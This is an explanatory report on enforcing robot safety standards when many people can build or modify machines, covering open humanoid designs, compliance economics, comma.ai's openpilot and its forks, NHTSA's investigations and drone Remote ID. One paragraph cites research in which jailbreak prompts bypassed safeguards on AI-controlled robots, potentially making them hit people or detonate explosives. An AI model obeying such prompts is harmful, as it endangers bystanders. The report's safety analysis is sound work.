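# Enforcing common safety rules when many people can build robots

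## Why a safety rule is harder to enforce when anyone can build the machine

Robot safety rules typically require an emergency stop, limit the speed of robots that work near people, or forbid anyone to mount a weapon on a robot. Governments put some of these rules into law, and standards bodies and industry groups write others. A common standard is a safety rule meant to bind every builder of a given kind of machine. A builder is anyone who makes, assembles or substantially alters a robot, from a company with thousands of staff to a student with a 3D printer.

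A common safety standard is fairly easy to enforce when a few companies make all the robots, because an inspector can visit each company. It gets harder when shops sell the parts and anyone can download the plans and software. The inspector then has to find thousands of builders, some of whom can save money or time, or add a forbidden function, by ignoring the standard. Breaking or avoiding a common standard while others follow it is called defection.

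### Asimov's single maker

The best-known robot safety rules are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which first appeared together in a 1942 short story. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. For enforcement, it is more useful to ask why every robot in the stories has these laws than whether the laws are good, which is what readers mostly argue about.

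The Laws of Robotics are enforceable in Asimov's stories for both technical and commercial reasons. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats the stories as a thought experiment in engineering and points out that Asimov put the Laws into the circuits of the "positronic brain" that every robot needs, so a robot is physically unable to break them. In "Evidence", a story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), a politician reminds a senior figure at U.S. Robots that the company is the only manufacturer of positronic robots in the Solar System. It leases its robots and never sells them, so it still owns each one and is responsible for what they all do. The government closely supervises the making of brains, and the company re-uses or destroys the brain when a robot wears out.

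Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel* (1954) gives another reason why no rival offers a different kind of robot. *asimov on building robots without the first law* (2023), an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, quotes the passage. A roboticist explains that designing a new type of brain can occupy a factory's entire research staff for up to a year, even with a standard theory that already contains the Laws. A brain without the Laws would need a new theory, and the roboticist estimates that the work would take fifty years. The detective in the scene finds it hard to believe that nobody has tried. The essay argues that if Asimov's world were combined with ours, there would soon be plenty of robots without the Laws.

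In Asimov's world, then, keeping the rule takes a builder no extra work, while breaking it would take half a century of research. In reality, following a safety rule is usually harder than breaking it. Even in the stories, a single maker can drop a rule as easily as it can impose one, so the Laws hold only while the company wants them to. In "Little Lost Robot", U.S. Robots leaves part of the First Law out of several robots because the ordinary ones kept wrecking themselves to rescue people from radiation that wasn't harming them.

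A less famous story, Boucher's *Robinc* (1943), comes closer to the present problem. A company that has long held a monopoly on robots loses it to a new law. Its president protests that the monopoly rested on control of the mechanisms that stop robots from harming living beings, and that the law has thrown this control away. The company's new rivals reply that other safety mechanisms exist and that the law still requires every maker to use some, though not necessarily the old company's. The president has a business to protect, but the worry is fair, because a duty on every maker does little good unless somebody can check that it is met.

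Real robots have never had Asimov's Laws. *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (Singer, 2009) quotes Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the company iRobot, as saying, "I can't build Asimov's laws in them." Another roboticist complained that the Laws are in English, which nobody knew how to program. This is less of an obstacle now that some robots run on AI models that take instructions in ordinary language. Singer also objects that armed forces provide much of the money for robotics research and want some robots that can kill, and that objection still holds.

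### Buying or building a robot in 2026

No company today is in the position of U.S. Robots. Humanoid robots, for example, have a roughly human form, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. A few years ago they typically sold in China for several hundred thousand yuan each. According to China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026), Noetix Robotics now sells one, the Bumi, for 9,998 yuan (about $1,475), and Unitree Robotics sells a two-armed version of its R1 from 26,900 yuan ($3,968). The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell from about 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 167,000 in the first three quarters of 2025. One cause, which also matters for small builders, is that more than half of a humanoid's core components, including motors and gear reducers, can come from electric car supply chains, according to an analyst the newspaper interviewed.

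In June 2026 Unitree began offering an R1 for immediate delivery at 29,900 yuan, and Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) reports that the robot supports development and customization. A customer who rewrites its software or rebuilds its arms, rather than just switching it on, becomes a builder, and the manufacturer may never know about the changes.

People can also build a robot from scratch using downloaded plans. Shen, Ramos Salinas and colleagues (2026), in *Arcadian*, present a humanoid that anyone can reproduce for about $6,800. The builder prints most of the structural parts on a desktop 3D printer, has some aluminium pieces cut by waterjet, and buys everything else ready-made. The team has released the design files, a parts list, an assembly guide and the code that trains the robot to walk, and it runs a chat server where builders can ask for help. One reason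 the team gives for the project is that import restrictions can limit which robots American laboratories may buy, while domestic robots can be expensive. Restricting finished robots can therefore lead more people to build their own.

Arcadian is one of several such designs. Shen and colleagues compare it with others whose plans are public, including these:

| Open design | Height | Weight | Approximate cost to build |
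|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Humanoid Lite | 0.80 m | 16 kg | $4,300 |
| ToddlerBot | 0.56 m | 3.4 kg | $6,000 |
| AGILOped | 1.10 m | 14.5 kg | $6,400 |
| Arcadian | 1.11 m | 20 kg | $6,800 |
| Duke Humanoid | 1.00 m | 30 kg | $16,000 |

The tools are ordinary as well. *AGILOped* (2025) describes a robot that a builder can make with a commercial 3D printer and basic tools.

These machines still have modest abilities. Arcadian has no hands, and its developers say that its walking is not yet perfect. In the walking test, it relied on a motion-capture system in the laboratory to measure its speed and height. In simulation, it moved a box from a table to a rack in all 60 trials, but the physical robot has only pushed boxes, with a person steering its arms. *Ruka-v2* (2026) offers free plans for a separate robot hand that costs under $1,500 in materials and requires no specialized equipment except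 a 3D printer. Even without hands, a 20 kg robot can hurt someone when it falls over.

### Body, control software and AI model

Who can remove a safety rule from a robot depends on which of three layers contains it: the body, the control software or the AI model, if the robot has one. The body is the frame, motors, sensors and batteries. The control software turns a command such as "walk forward" into joint movements and keeps the machine upright. The AI model processes camera images and spoken or written requests to select the robot's actions.

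The manufacturer of a closed commercial robot largely controls its body. Shen and colleagues complain that buyers often cannot modify the motors, transmission or electronics, and that outside programmers can use only the functions the manufacturer exposes. Someone building from an open design picks every part. Arcadian's plans include a wireless relay, a remote switch that cuts the power to all the motors. A builder who leaves it out and connects the batteries directly should get a robot that walks just as well. A law requiring such a relay in every humanoid would be an equipment mandate, a legal requirement that a machine contain a given safety feature or be built in a given way.

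The control software is often free. Arcadian uses ROS 2, a version of the open-source framework ROS, which has nearly 1.3 million users according to *NVIDIA Isaac ROS 5.0 Advances Agentic, Open Source Robotics Development* (Washabaugh, 2026). Anyone may copy open-source software, change it and publish the result. A modified copy maintained by someone other than the original developer is called a fork. If a speed limit exists only as a line in this software, a programmer can delete the line and publish the fork, and builders who can't program can then download it.

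AI models for robots have gone the same way. *HWAM* (2026) lists among recent systems the open-source OpenVLA and GR00T N1, an open model for humanoids that the chipmaker NVIDIA has since updated several times. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of open models, cites newer releases such as Xiaomi-Robotics-0. In November 2026 NVIDIA introduced a successor, GR00T 2, at a robotics conference. Docca's *Practice Makes Precise* (2026) reports that NVIDIA was presenting a set of new open technologies there. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the numbers it learned in training, which lets anyone run the model on their own computer and train it further. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse a customer or quickly tighten the model's restrictions, but a developer has no such control over a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

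Users can sometimes get past a model's restrictions without changing its weights. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, bypassed the safeguards of AI-controlled robots. Such attacks could, for example, make a robot deliberately collide with people or detonate explosives.

If a builder replaces a robot's AI model, a speed limit in the control software still applies. Replacing the control software removes that limit, leaving only the physical limits of the motors. A rule in a deeper layer therefore takes more work to remove, but the builder of a home-built robot can reach every layer.

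Even when many people can build robots, they may still depend on a few suppliers. Liu (2026) argues in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that control over computing, models and platforms can become concentrated in a few hands even when many separate organizations deploy the robots. Arcadian shows this on a small scale. All 19 of its motors come from one company, Damiao, and its onboard computer is an NVIDIA product. In October 2026, NVIDIA added a reference humanoid, a model design for others to build on, to its robotics platform. Rojas (2026) describes the aim in *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* as drawing more industrial robot makers into a single software stack.

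A supplier that most builders depend on is a possible chokepoint, which is a stage that most builders must pass through and where somebody can enforce a rule. Import, a sales platform, a key part and a software provider can all be chokepoints, but what an enforcer can see differs between them. A customs officer can open the crate and look for the relay. A motor supplier can turn a customer away or weaken its motors for everyone, but it cannot tell from an order for 19 motors whether the buyer intends to fit a relay.

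### When a builder complies

Some builders would follow a safety rule whatever it cost them, out of conscience or habit. For the others, a simple condition describes the choice. A builder complies when

c ≤ p × F + M

where c is the cost of compliance, p the probability that an authority catches a violator, F the penalty, and M the value of the market access that a violator loses. The cost c covers parts, testing and delay, plus the value of any forbidden function the builder gives up, minus whatever the builder personally gains from a safer machine. (If a violator loses the market only after getting caught, M belongs inside the bracket, and the right-hand side becomes p × (F + M).) The condition looks at one builder alone; formal models of builders racing one another add the pressure that comes from what rivals do.

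The condition can give very different results for different people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law requires a wireless power cut-off in every humanoid, and a large firm sells 10,000 robots a year. The part costs $50 per robot and the testing $500,000, so c is $1 million a year. If the firm cheats, it has a 50 percent chance of being caught and fined $1 million, so the expected penalty is $500,000. That is less than c, so the fine alone would not deter it. But shops and foreign regulators refuse robots without a certificate, and the firm would lose sales worth $20 million a year in profit. The right-hand side is therefore $20.5 million, and the firm complies. It would do so even if nobody ever inspected or fined it, because the lost sales alone exceed c.

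Suppose a hobbyist builds one robot and has nothing to sell, so market access is worth nothing. A cut-off switch costs $200, including a day's work to fit it. If the chance of getting caught without one is one in a thousand and the fine is $10,000, the expected penalty is $10, and a hobbyist who looks only at the money leaves the switch out. Changing that with fines alone would take a fine of $200,000, which few courts would want to impose. If the fine stayed at $10,000, the authority would have to inspect garages and spare bedrooms and catch one violator in fifty.

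The chance of getting caught also falls as the number of builders grows. An agency that can make 200 inspections a year can visit each of 20 manufacturers ten times. With 20,000 builders, it can reach only one in a hundred, and only if it has a list of them, which it may well not have. Liu observes that no widely adopted public system tracks quickly and precisely where AI-driven robots are in use, and that the usual statistics count industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. Those statistics don't include robots in private garages.

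Product regulation usually works by rewarding compliance and making violations easier to detect. In conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks that a product meets the rules before anyone sells or uses it. Where shops and customs officers insist on the resulting certificate, makers who comply are rewarded with access to the market. In market surveillance, authorities inspect products already on sale or in use and can order their withdrawal, which raises the chance of detection. Both tools work well on companies that sell products but have little effect on people who build robots without selling them. Some laws accept this limit and include a home-built exemption, which frees machines made for personal use from the rules for commercial makers.

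Open designs can lower the cost of compliance. If the published plans include the relay and the assembly guide shows where to put it, most people will fit it. Leaving it out might save $5 and would mean departing from the instructions. The hobbyist in the example would then comply, since the expected penalty is $10. This default works on builders who are indifferent, but not on someone who wants the forbidden function, because for that person c includes everything the function is worth.

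### Harms that add up and weakest-link harms

How many people can break a safety rule before it fails depends on how the harm comes about. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared shared protections in which everyone's efforts add up with those in which only the weakest effort counts. His example of a weakest link was a low-lying island where each resident maintains a section of the sea wall. Floodwater comes in over the lowest section, however high the rest of the wall is.

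Suppose there are 500 builders, and each complies with probability 0.99, independently of the others. On average, five break the rule. That is a good result if the total harm is simply the sum of the harm from each builder. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a compliant builder's robots injure one person every ten years and a violator's injure one person a year. Full compliance would mean 50 injuries a year, and no compliance would mean 500. With five violators, the expected number is 54.5, so the rule delivers 99 percent of the benefit of full compliance.

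If one violator is enough to cause the harm, the same 99 percent is close to useless. The chance that all 500 comply is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times:

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7 percent. For a 95 percent chance that nobody defects, each builder would have to comply with probability 0.9999. With only five builders, 0.99 each would give the same 95 percent. This is the arithmetic behind the comfort of Asimov's single maker.

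The calculation assumes that builders decide separately, but often they do not. If all 500 copy one of five published designs, and each design has the required feature with probability 0.99, the chance of full compliance is back to 95 percent. Copying can also reduce compliance if people copy a design that lacks the feature.

Most robot accidents are harms that add up. A robot that topples over or crushes a finger injures whoever is next to it, regardless of the safeguards on other robots. The causes of accidental harm that Perlo and colleagues list are mostly of this kind: faulty hardware, badly specified goals, and a model trained in simulation that makes errors in the real world. To reduce such accidents, an enforcer can concentrate on whoever has the most robots. If one firm has 10,000 robots in use and 500 hobbyists have one each, the firm's compliance alone covers 95 percent of them.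 Exempting home-built robots would sacrifice little safety in that case, and the expense of searching garages would far outweigh the harm it prevented.

Deliberate harm is different, because someone who intends it will look for a robot without safeguards or build one. Whether one such robot is enough to defeat the rule depends on how much damage it can do. A 20 kg robot that pushes boxes probably can't do much, and the damage still adds up one incident at a time. A stronger robot with working hands and a capable AI model could do more. One builder can also spread the problem by removing a safeguard from shared software and posting the altered version for anyone to download. Where one violator is enough, fines and spot checks on individual builders will not produce 99.99 percent compliance. An enforcer would need to control something that even hobbyists must use, or target the harmful act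 instead of the missing safeguard.

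## Openpilot: a driving system that anyone can install and modify

A car owner in the United States can buy a device for $999, fix it to the windscreen in about 15 minutes and have the car steer itself along a motorway. The device is made by comma.ai, a small company that the hacker George Hotz founded in 2015, and runs openpilot, driver-assistance software that the company publishes for anyone to copy and change. An owner who installs the device has substantially altered the car and is therefore a builder. About 30,000 of the devices are in use. Both comma.ai and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), have tried to limit what these builders put on the road.

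### How the device drives a car

Most recent cars can already steer, accelerate and brake on electronic command, because their built-in lane-keeping and cruise-control systems work that way. The commands travel over the network that connects the car's computers, and Comma.ai's device plugs into this network with a cable. The device's cameras film the road, and a neural network trained on recorded driving predicts the path the car should take. Control software then turns the path into steering and speed commands, which the car's own motors and brakes carry out.

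Every command first passes through a small separate processor called the panda. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an undated post on the company's blog, the panda sends commands to the car only while cruise control is on, and it stops as soon as the driver presses the brake. It also limits the software's use of steering and speed commands. A second safeguard, driver monitoring, uses a camera pointed at the driver and sounds an alert when the driver looks away for too long.

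On some car models, openpilot controls both steering and speed. On others it only keeps the car in the middle of its lane, and the carmaker's own cruise control still does the braking (*三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查*, 2026, an article from the Chinese car-industry publication 汽车商业评论). In both cases openpilot is a Level 2 system, which means that the driver has to watch the road throughout and remains responsible.

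Openpilot limits how hard it can steer, but safety still depends heavily on the driver. According to comma.ai's published safety policy, *Safety*, a car takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways under the strongest steering command allowed. A medium-sized car in the middle of an American motorway lane has roughly that much room before it crosses the line. The driver has a fair chance of grabbing the wheel in that time if they are watching the road, but almost none if they are reading a text message.

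These safeguards protect against dangerous actions, such as jerking the wheel, but do not ensure that the car acts when it needs to. According to the blog post, doing nothing is always safe in a Level 2 system, and a driver must never rely on the car to act. A fork could therefore keep every limit in the panda, pass every safety test and still drive into a parked lorry.

### What the regulator's letter achieved in 2016

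Comma.ai first planned to sell a finished product. In September 2016 Hotz announced the comma one, which was to cost $999 plus $24 a month and ship before the end of the year. On 27 October NHTSA sent the company a letter with a special order attached, which is a legal demand for information. The order asked, among other things, how the product worked and how the company had tested it. Comma.ai had until 10 November to answer and faced a fine of up to $21,000 for each day it was late. In the letter, the agency strongly encouraged the company to delay sales until it could ensure that the product was safe, but did not forbid them.

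NHTSA had little power to forbid driver-assistance systems in advance. American car and parts makers certify their own products, and the agency steps in afterwards, when a product breaks a federal safety standard or has a dangerous defect. It had no standard for systems of this kind. That had hardly changed by March 2026, when the NTSB, the independent federal board that investigates accidents, noted in its findings on two fatal crashes of Ford cars that Level 2 systems generally lacked federal guidance and standards. A company with good test results could have answered the agency's questions in 2016 and gone ahead.

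Hotz cancelled the comma one the next day, writing on Twitter that he would much rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers. On 30 November comma.ai published the code of openpilot, along with plans for a device to run it. Hobbyists could build the device from a smartphone, a 3D-printed case and some electronics. At first openpilot worked with only a couple of Honda and Acura models. The company released the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice.

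If NHTSA wanted to keep an unproven product off the market, it succeeded within a day. But five weeks later the same technology was available in a form that was harder to regulate. Each owner now assembled a device, chose a version of the software and took the risk, whereas with the comma one a single company would have chosen the hardware, supplied the software and been responsible for both.

The change did nothing to keep drivers attentive either. CleanTechnica's *Comma.ai Adds Driver Monitoring To Its Self-Driving Software Stack* (2018) describes the camera-based driver monitoring that comma.ai added in July 2018. That was about 20 months after the first release. If the agency had still been in talks with comma.ai about selling the comma one, it could have pressed for monitoring earlier, though nobody can know whether comma.ai would have agreed, given that Hotz gave up after one letter.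 The letter may also have prevented some crashes by making the system harder to obtain. Few people are willing to solder a circuit board to get a driving system, so the number of cars running openpilot probably stayed low while the software was at its crudest.

That effect wore off as the company went back to selling hardware. In 2017 it began selling the panda as a separate accessory, and in 2018 it began selling a "dashcam" on which buyers could install openpilot themselves. Hardware and software remained separate with a later device, the comma three. According to instructions reproduced by the openpilot fork Apilot, the owner types in the web address of the software to install. One address installs comma.ai's release, and putting another developer's username into a similar address installs that developer's fork. The current model, the comma four, costs $999, the same as the product that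 Hotz cancelled.

The letter therefore only delayed sales of a finished device. Comma.ai again has a product to sell, so fines and recalls matter to it. In the meantime, the code has become public, and neither NHTSA nor comma.ai can withdraw it.

### The law against disabling safety equipment

One federal law deals directly with tampering, the "make inoperative" rule in section 30122 of title 49 of the United States Code. It prohibits manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling safety equipment installed in a vehicle to meet a federal standard, unless they reasonably believe that nobody will use the vehicle in that condition except for purposes such as testing during a repair.

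Owners are not on the list. NHTSA has confirmed this in many letters answering questions from the public: the rule does not stop people from modifying their own vehicles, though state law may. A garage that disconnects a customer's airbag breaks federal law, while a customer who does it at home does not. In practice the rule works like a home-built exemption. (European law goes further and puts duties on some people who modify machines.)

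The rule also covers only equipment that a federal standard requires. Carmakers fit adaptive cruise control and lane centring by choice, so even a garage may replace them with openpilot. Automatic emergency braking, which stops the car when a collision is imminent, has been voluntary too. In 2024, NHTSA adopted a standard that would make it compulsory in new cars by September 2029.

That standard could affect some forks. Apilot, a Korean fork for Hyundai and Kia cars, can take over speed control from the car's own cruise-control unit. According to its instructions, this turns off automatic emergency braking on cars with the original wiring. Once a standard requires that braking, a garage that set up such a car for a customer would probably be breaking the law. The customer could use the free software to make the same change at home, and the federal rule would not apply.

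Comma.ai's position is less clear. It manufactures vehicle equipment, but its customers install that equipment, so it can argue that it never disables anything itself. But NHTSA has other ways to deal with a seller. In 2018 it told the company behind the Autopilot Buddy, a weight that silenced a Tesla's reminders to hold the steering wheel, to stop selling the device in the United States. It can also order a manufacturer to recall defective equipment.

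It is doubtful whether these powers extend to the developer of a fork. In guidance from September 2016, NHTSA considered vehicle software to be equipment, which might make even a volunteer programmer a manufacturer. But a recall requires someone who can identify the customers and pay for a remedy. A volunteer who gives code away has no customer list and no sales to lose, and may live in another country.

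### Comma.ai's rules for forks

Comma.ai could not take the code back, so it wrote rules for people who modify it. Under its safety policy, developers of forks must not disable or weaken driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering, acceleration and braking. A fork that changes any of the safety code may not use the openpilot trademark. It must also keep the full set of safety tests, add tests for its changes, and pass them all. Comma.ai threatens to ban developers who break these rules, and their users, from its servers.

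In the blog post, comma.ai invites developers to change almost everything outside this core, including the neural network, the screen, the tuning, the controls, the sensors and the device itself. In the terms used earlier for robots, comma.ai leaves the AI model and most of the control software open and protects only a thin layer between them and the body. This is sensible because a small piece of code is easier to test than a neural network. It also makes the common standard easy to follow, since developers can improve the display or make cornering smoother without touching the safety code.

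The trademark is the company's only legally enforceable sanction, and it protects only a name. In *Sent C&D on MIT Licensed Code*, an undated forum post, the developer of a fork for Ford cars quotes a letter from comma.ai's lawyers. Another forum member explains that Fords cut off steering commands from openpilot after about ten seconds, except when the car is parking itself at low speed. The developer's fork got round this by reporting a false low speed to the steering system, which would then accept parking commands on the motorway. According to the same member, Hotz objected that a fault could then turn the wheel hard enough at high speed to crash or flip the car.

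The lawyers called the practice dangerous and asked the developer to stop using and sharing it. They also demanded that he stop using the names "comma" and "openpilot". He removed the names from his project and kept the code. The MIT licence allowed that, as several people in the discussion pointed out. It has no clause forbidding harmful uses, which would have given comma.ai stronger grounds to object. The discussion gives mostly the developer's side, but some of his critics there rightly point out that he had switched off the panda's check on which commands may reach the car, which he described as a temporary step during development.

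Openpilot normally uploads driving data to comma.ai, and owners can view their recorded trips online. A ban from the servers takes this away, so it penalizes only owners who value it. Owners can also avoid detection by turning off data collection. In the condition for compliance set out earlier, p is then close to zero and F is the value of an online trip log.

That has done little to deter Apilot's developers. They state that comma.ai has put Apilot on a list of unsafe forks, probably because of changes to driver monitoring and "various convenience options". They warn that comma.ai will ban any device that uploads data while running Apilot, and tell anyone with doubts not to install it, but the code is still online. One option turns cruise control back on when the driver releases the brake pedal. Another lets the driver shorten the distance to the car in front, with a note in Korean that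 this risks a rear-end collision.

Other developers enforce the rules themselves. sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications* forbids weakened driver monitoring in every official version of that fork. It also forbids restarting speed control when the driver releases the brake, a function that Apilot offers. Anyone who breaks the rules can be banned from both sunnypilot's and comma.ai's channels. For developers who want users, testers and help with bugs, losing a community may matter more than a lawyer's letter. That loss matters much less to developers who already have a community elsewhere, as Apilot's do in Korea.

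Banning the users of a dangerous fork from its servers also deprives comma.ai of data from the cars it should worry about most. After a crash, the company may not be able to tell a regulator what the device was doing. NTSB described a similar problem in its Ford findings, where it warned that investigators can't get crash information if the manufacturer doesn't know about the crash.

Comma.ai could take a stronger measure, because it makes the hardware on which most people run openpilot. It could build future devices to accept only safety code it has approved, and leave the rest of the software open. That would not stop everybody, since openpilot can also run on an ordinary computer with a webcam, a panda and a cable. But people who wanted to change the safety code would have to assemble that hardware instead of doing a two-minute download, and most owners who only want a handy extra feature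 would probably not bother. The restriction would also hinder developers with good reasons to change the safety code, such as adding support for a car that comma.ai has no interest in.

### The investigation of 2026

On 21 September 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of comma.ai's products, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. Lambert (2026) summarizes the agency's opening document in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*. The investigation covers openpilot and an estimated 30,000 devices from the last three generations, the comma three, comma 3X and comma four. In five crashes, cars with these devices ran into stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four of the five injured 11 others, some seriously.

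NHTSA learned of the crashes from a consumer complaint, contacts with the police and reports under its Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. It has confirmed that comma.ai's system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", but has not said that it was in all five. Based on the data so far, NHTSA believes that openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead.

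The agency also quotes the company's advertising, which promises "hands free driving for the car you already have" and says the software can drive for hours without intervention. The small print requires drivers to stay alert and be ready to take over at any time. A notice in capital letters accompanying openpilot's code goes further, describing it as alpha-quality software for research and "not a product". These disclaimers are hard to reconcile with the advertising, and a regulator deciding how people will foreseeably use a device is likely to give the advertising more weight.

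The crash with the most public detail happened in February 2026 in Ascension Parish, Louisiana. A 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car that was standing in the left lane with its warning lights on while officers dealt with an earlier accident. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), relaying the technology site TechCrunch, reports these details from a state police statement that appears to match the crash in NHTSA's records. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a fork of openpilot. Comma.ai told NHTSA, in a report that Lambert found in the agency's public data, that the device appeared to have been running third-party software.

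Lambert found four of the five crash reports in the released data. The fifth, which covers the other fatal crash, is missing, so that crash has no public description. NHTSA believes that several of the crashes, including at least one of the fatal ones, may have involved forks or modified versions of openpilot.

Nobody has established that modified software caused the two deaths in Louisiana. 汽车商业评论 points out that a device can have power without openpilot being in control, and that even when openpilot is in control, different systems may be operating the steering, accelerator and brakes. If the carmaker's cruise control was responsible for braking, then the failure to brake was not openpilot's. Investigators also need to find out where the driver was looking and whether any alert sounded.

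Even if FrogPilot was in full control, its changes may not have contributed to the crash. A fork keeps most of the original's code, including its weaknesses. According to IT之家, comma.ai's website warns that stationary vehicles in the same lane can affect the performance of openpilot's cruise control, and that the software deliberately limits how hard it brakes. Driver-assistance systems have long had trouble with stationary vehicles, and NHTSA has investigated Tesla and Ford over similar crashes.

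Openpilot can replay recorded drives on an ordinary computer, which would help to separate the two explanations. If the device in the Toyota kept its video and sensor data, engineers could run the same final seconds through FrogPilot and through the version of openpilot it was based on. If both missed the police car, the weakness was probably in the original openpilot software. If only FrogPilot missed it, the developer's changes would be the most likely cause. Neither result would explain why the driver did not brake.

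The number of deaths does not show that openpilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Owners have driven about 415 million miles with comma.ai's devices, so three deaths is roughly 0.7 per 100 million miles, compared with a little over one for all American traffic. But this comparison is biased in openpilot's favour. The total includes miles that people drove by hand with the device installed, openpilot is mostly for motorways, which are safer than other roads, and NHTSA is looking at only one type of crash, and only the cases it happened to hear about. For the same reasons, these figures cannot show whether forks are worse than the original. That would require the number of miles driven on each fork, and owners who turn off data collection leave no record of theirs.

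Openness does not clearly explain poor driver monitoring either. Ford develops BlueCruise itself, and owners cannot replace it with a modified version. In March 2026, the NTSB found that its driver monitoring missed some glances away from the road and could not tell attention to the road from attention to a phone held in front of it. In 2020, *Consumer Reports* rated an earlier comma.ai device above the big carmakers' systems, partly because of how it kept drivers attentive.

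Neither comma.ai nor Hotz, who left its day-to-day operations in 2022, had replied to TechCrunch's questions by late September. The company kept selling the comma four and released a new version of openpilot on 23 October. If NHTSA finds enough cause for concern, its next step is an engineering analysis, a more thorough study that can lead to a recall. At the start of December, the ten newest entries in NHTSA's investigations database, dated 23 October to 19 November, included no engineering analysis involving comma.ai.

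A recall would be harder for Comma.ai than for a company that runs its whole fleet. The same database shows that after Waymo's driverless taxis had passed stopped school buses, Waymo installed corrected software on every affected vehicle by 17 November 2025. Most of the incidents NHTSA has counted came after that date, so the agency is now asking whether the correction was good enough. Comma.ai could send an update to owners of the standard version, but for FrogPilot or Apilot it would depend on volunteers to copy the change and on owners to install it.

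Still, NHTSA knows about the Louisiana fork at least partly because comma.ai sells the device it ran on and has to report crashes. If the owner had built the device from the 2016 plans, no company would have had to report the crash. So even a seller that cannot control what people install may be worth regulating as a source of information.

### Should the maker of an open robot be liable?

Ryan Calo, an American law professor, considered who should pay for such injuries before openpilot existed. In "Open Robotics" (*Maryland Law Review*, 2011), he described open robots as machines that have no fixed purpose, run third-party software, and are designed for their owners to modify. He expected them to develop faster than closed robots, much as personal computers had flourished because anyone could write programs for them.

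Calo saw one important difference between computers and robots. When a computer crashes, its owner usually loses some work, and American courts rarely make a software company pay for that. But if a robot breaks somebody's arm, the injured person will look for a defendant with money, usually the manufacturer rather than the owner or the author of a free program. A manufacturer cannot foresee everything people will do with an open robot, so it cannot estimate what the lawsuits will cost. Calo feared that investors would instead fund closed robots with a few set functions, and that the United States would fall behind countries where people sue less.

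Calo proposed a selective immunity under which a company that makes an open platform would not be liable for what users do with it, but would remain liable for faults in the platform itself. He pointed to two federal laws as precedents. One protects websites from liability for most of what their users post, and the other protects gun manufacturers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products.

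Immunity might weaken the incentive to prevent misuse. The maker of a platform decides how easy it is to remove a safeguard, and can predict some removals. Comma.ai knows that some drivers want weaker monitoring, because it keeps a list of the forks that provide it. A company with full immunity for modified versions would have less reason to keep such a list, let alone redesign its hardware.

F. Patrick Hubbard, another law professor, argued in "Sophisticated 'Robots'" (2014) that the existing system already strikes a fair balance between safety and innovation. Under ordinary product liability law, a manufacturer can often escape liability when somebody else's substantial change to the product caused the injury. That defence is weaker if the change was foreseeable. A company that publishes its code and asks people to modify it can hardly claim that it didn't foresee modifications, so Calo's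 concern on this point is justified.

Immunity would also leave some victims without compensation. Drivers must carry insurance, but the legal minimum can be small. In Louisiana, it has long been $30,000 for all the injuries and deaths in one accident. A developer who releases a free fork may have no insurance. Owners of humanoid robots generally don't have to insure them, so someone injured by a modified robot could be worse off than a victim of a car crash.

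The history of comma.ai gives Calo's prediction only limited support. The company has sold open devices for years without immunity from private lawsuits. A regulator's demand for information stopped its first product, and such immunity would not have prevented that. Its licence terms require users to cover any claims against the company that arise from their use of the software, but an injured passenger or a police officer never agreed to those terms. A small firm may also accept a risk that a large one would not, because it has less to lose in court. The big carmakers have kept their systems closed, as Calo would have expected, but they have plenty of other reasons to do so.

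The Louisiana crash shows how hard his rule could be to apply. Comma.ai would be immune if FrogPilot's changes caused the crash, but liable if FrogPilot inherited the fault from openpilot. If Toyota's system was controlling the brakes, someone else might be liable. A court could settle these questions only with good records from the device, and a fork can turn off record-keeping. Under a simple immunity, the platform's maker would benefit from missing records, because nobody could prove that the fault was in the original software.

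A conditional immunity would avoid some of this. The maker could be immune from liability for modified versions only if the device keeps a crash record that those versions cannot switch off, and only if removing a core safeguard takes more than entering a different web address. Comma.ai would then have a financial reason to lock the panda's safety code and leave the rest of openpilot open. The condition would cover people who buy the device, but not the much smaller number who build the whole device from the published plans.

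## Drones: identification signals and no-fly software

A hobbyist who assembles a drone from parts has built a robot that can fly over a crowd or into the path of a helicopter. In the United States, two safety features, Remote ID and geofencing, have limited what drone owners can do. Remote ID broadcasts a drone's identity and position, and federal rules require it on most drones. Geofencing is software that keeps a drone out of restricted areas. No federal rule requires it. The Chinese company DJI, which dominates the American market, adopted geofencing voluntarily and removed its mandatory blocks in the United States in January 2025.

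### What a drone broadcasts

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, describes Remote ID as a digital licence plate. The drone sends a short message at least once a second over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, which an ordinary phone can pick up. The FAA's *Part 89—Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) lists what a drone with factory-fitted Remote ID must send: a serial number or temporary session ID, the drone's position, altitude and speed, the position and altitude of the pilot's controls, the time, and whether there is an emergency. The drone must test the system before each flight and be unable to take off unless it is broadcasting. Makers must also design the system to be harder to tamper with.

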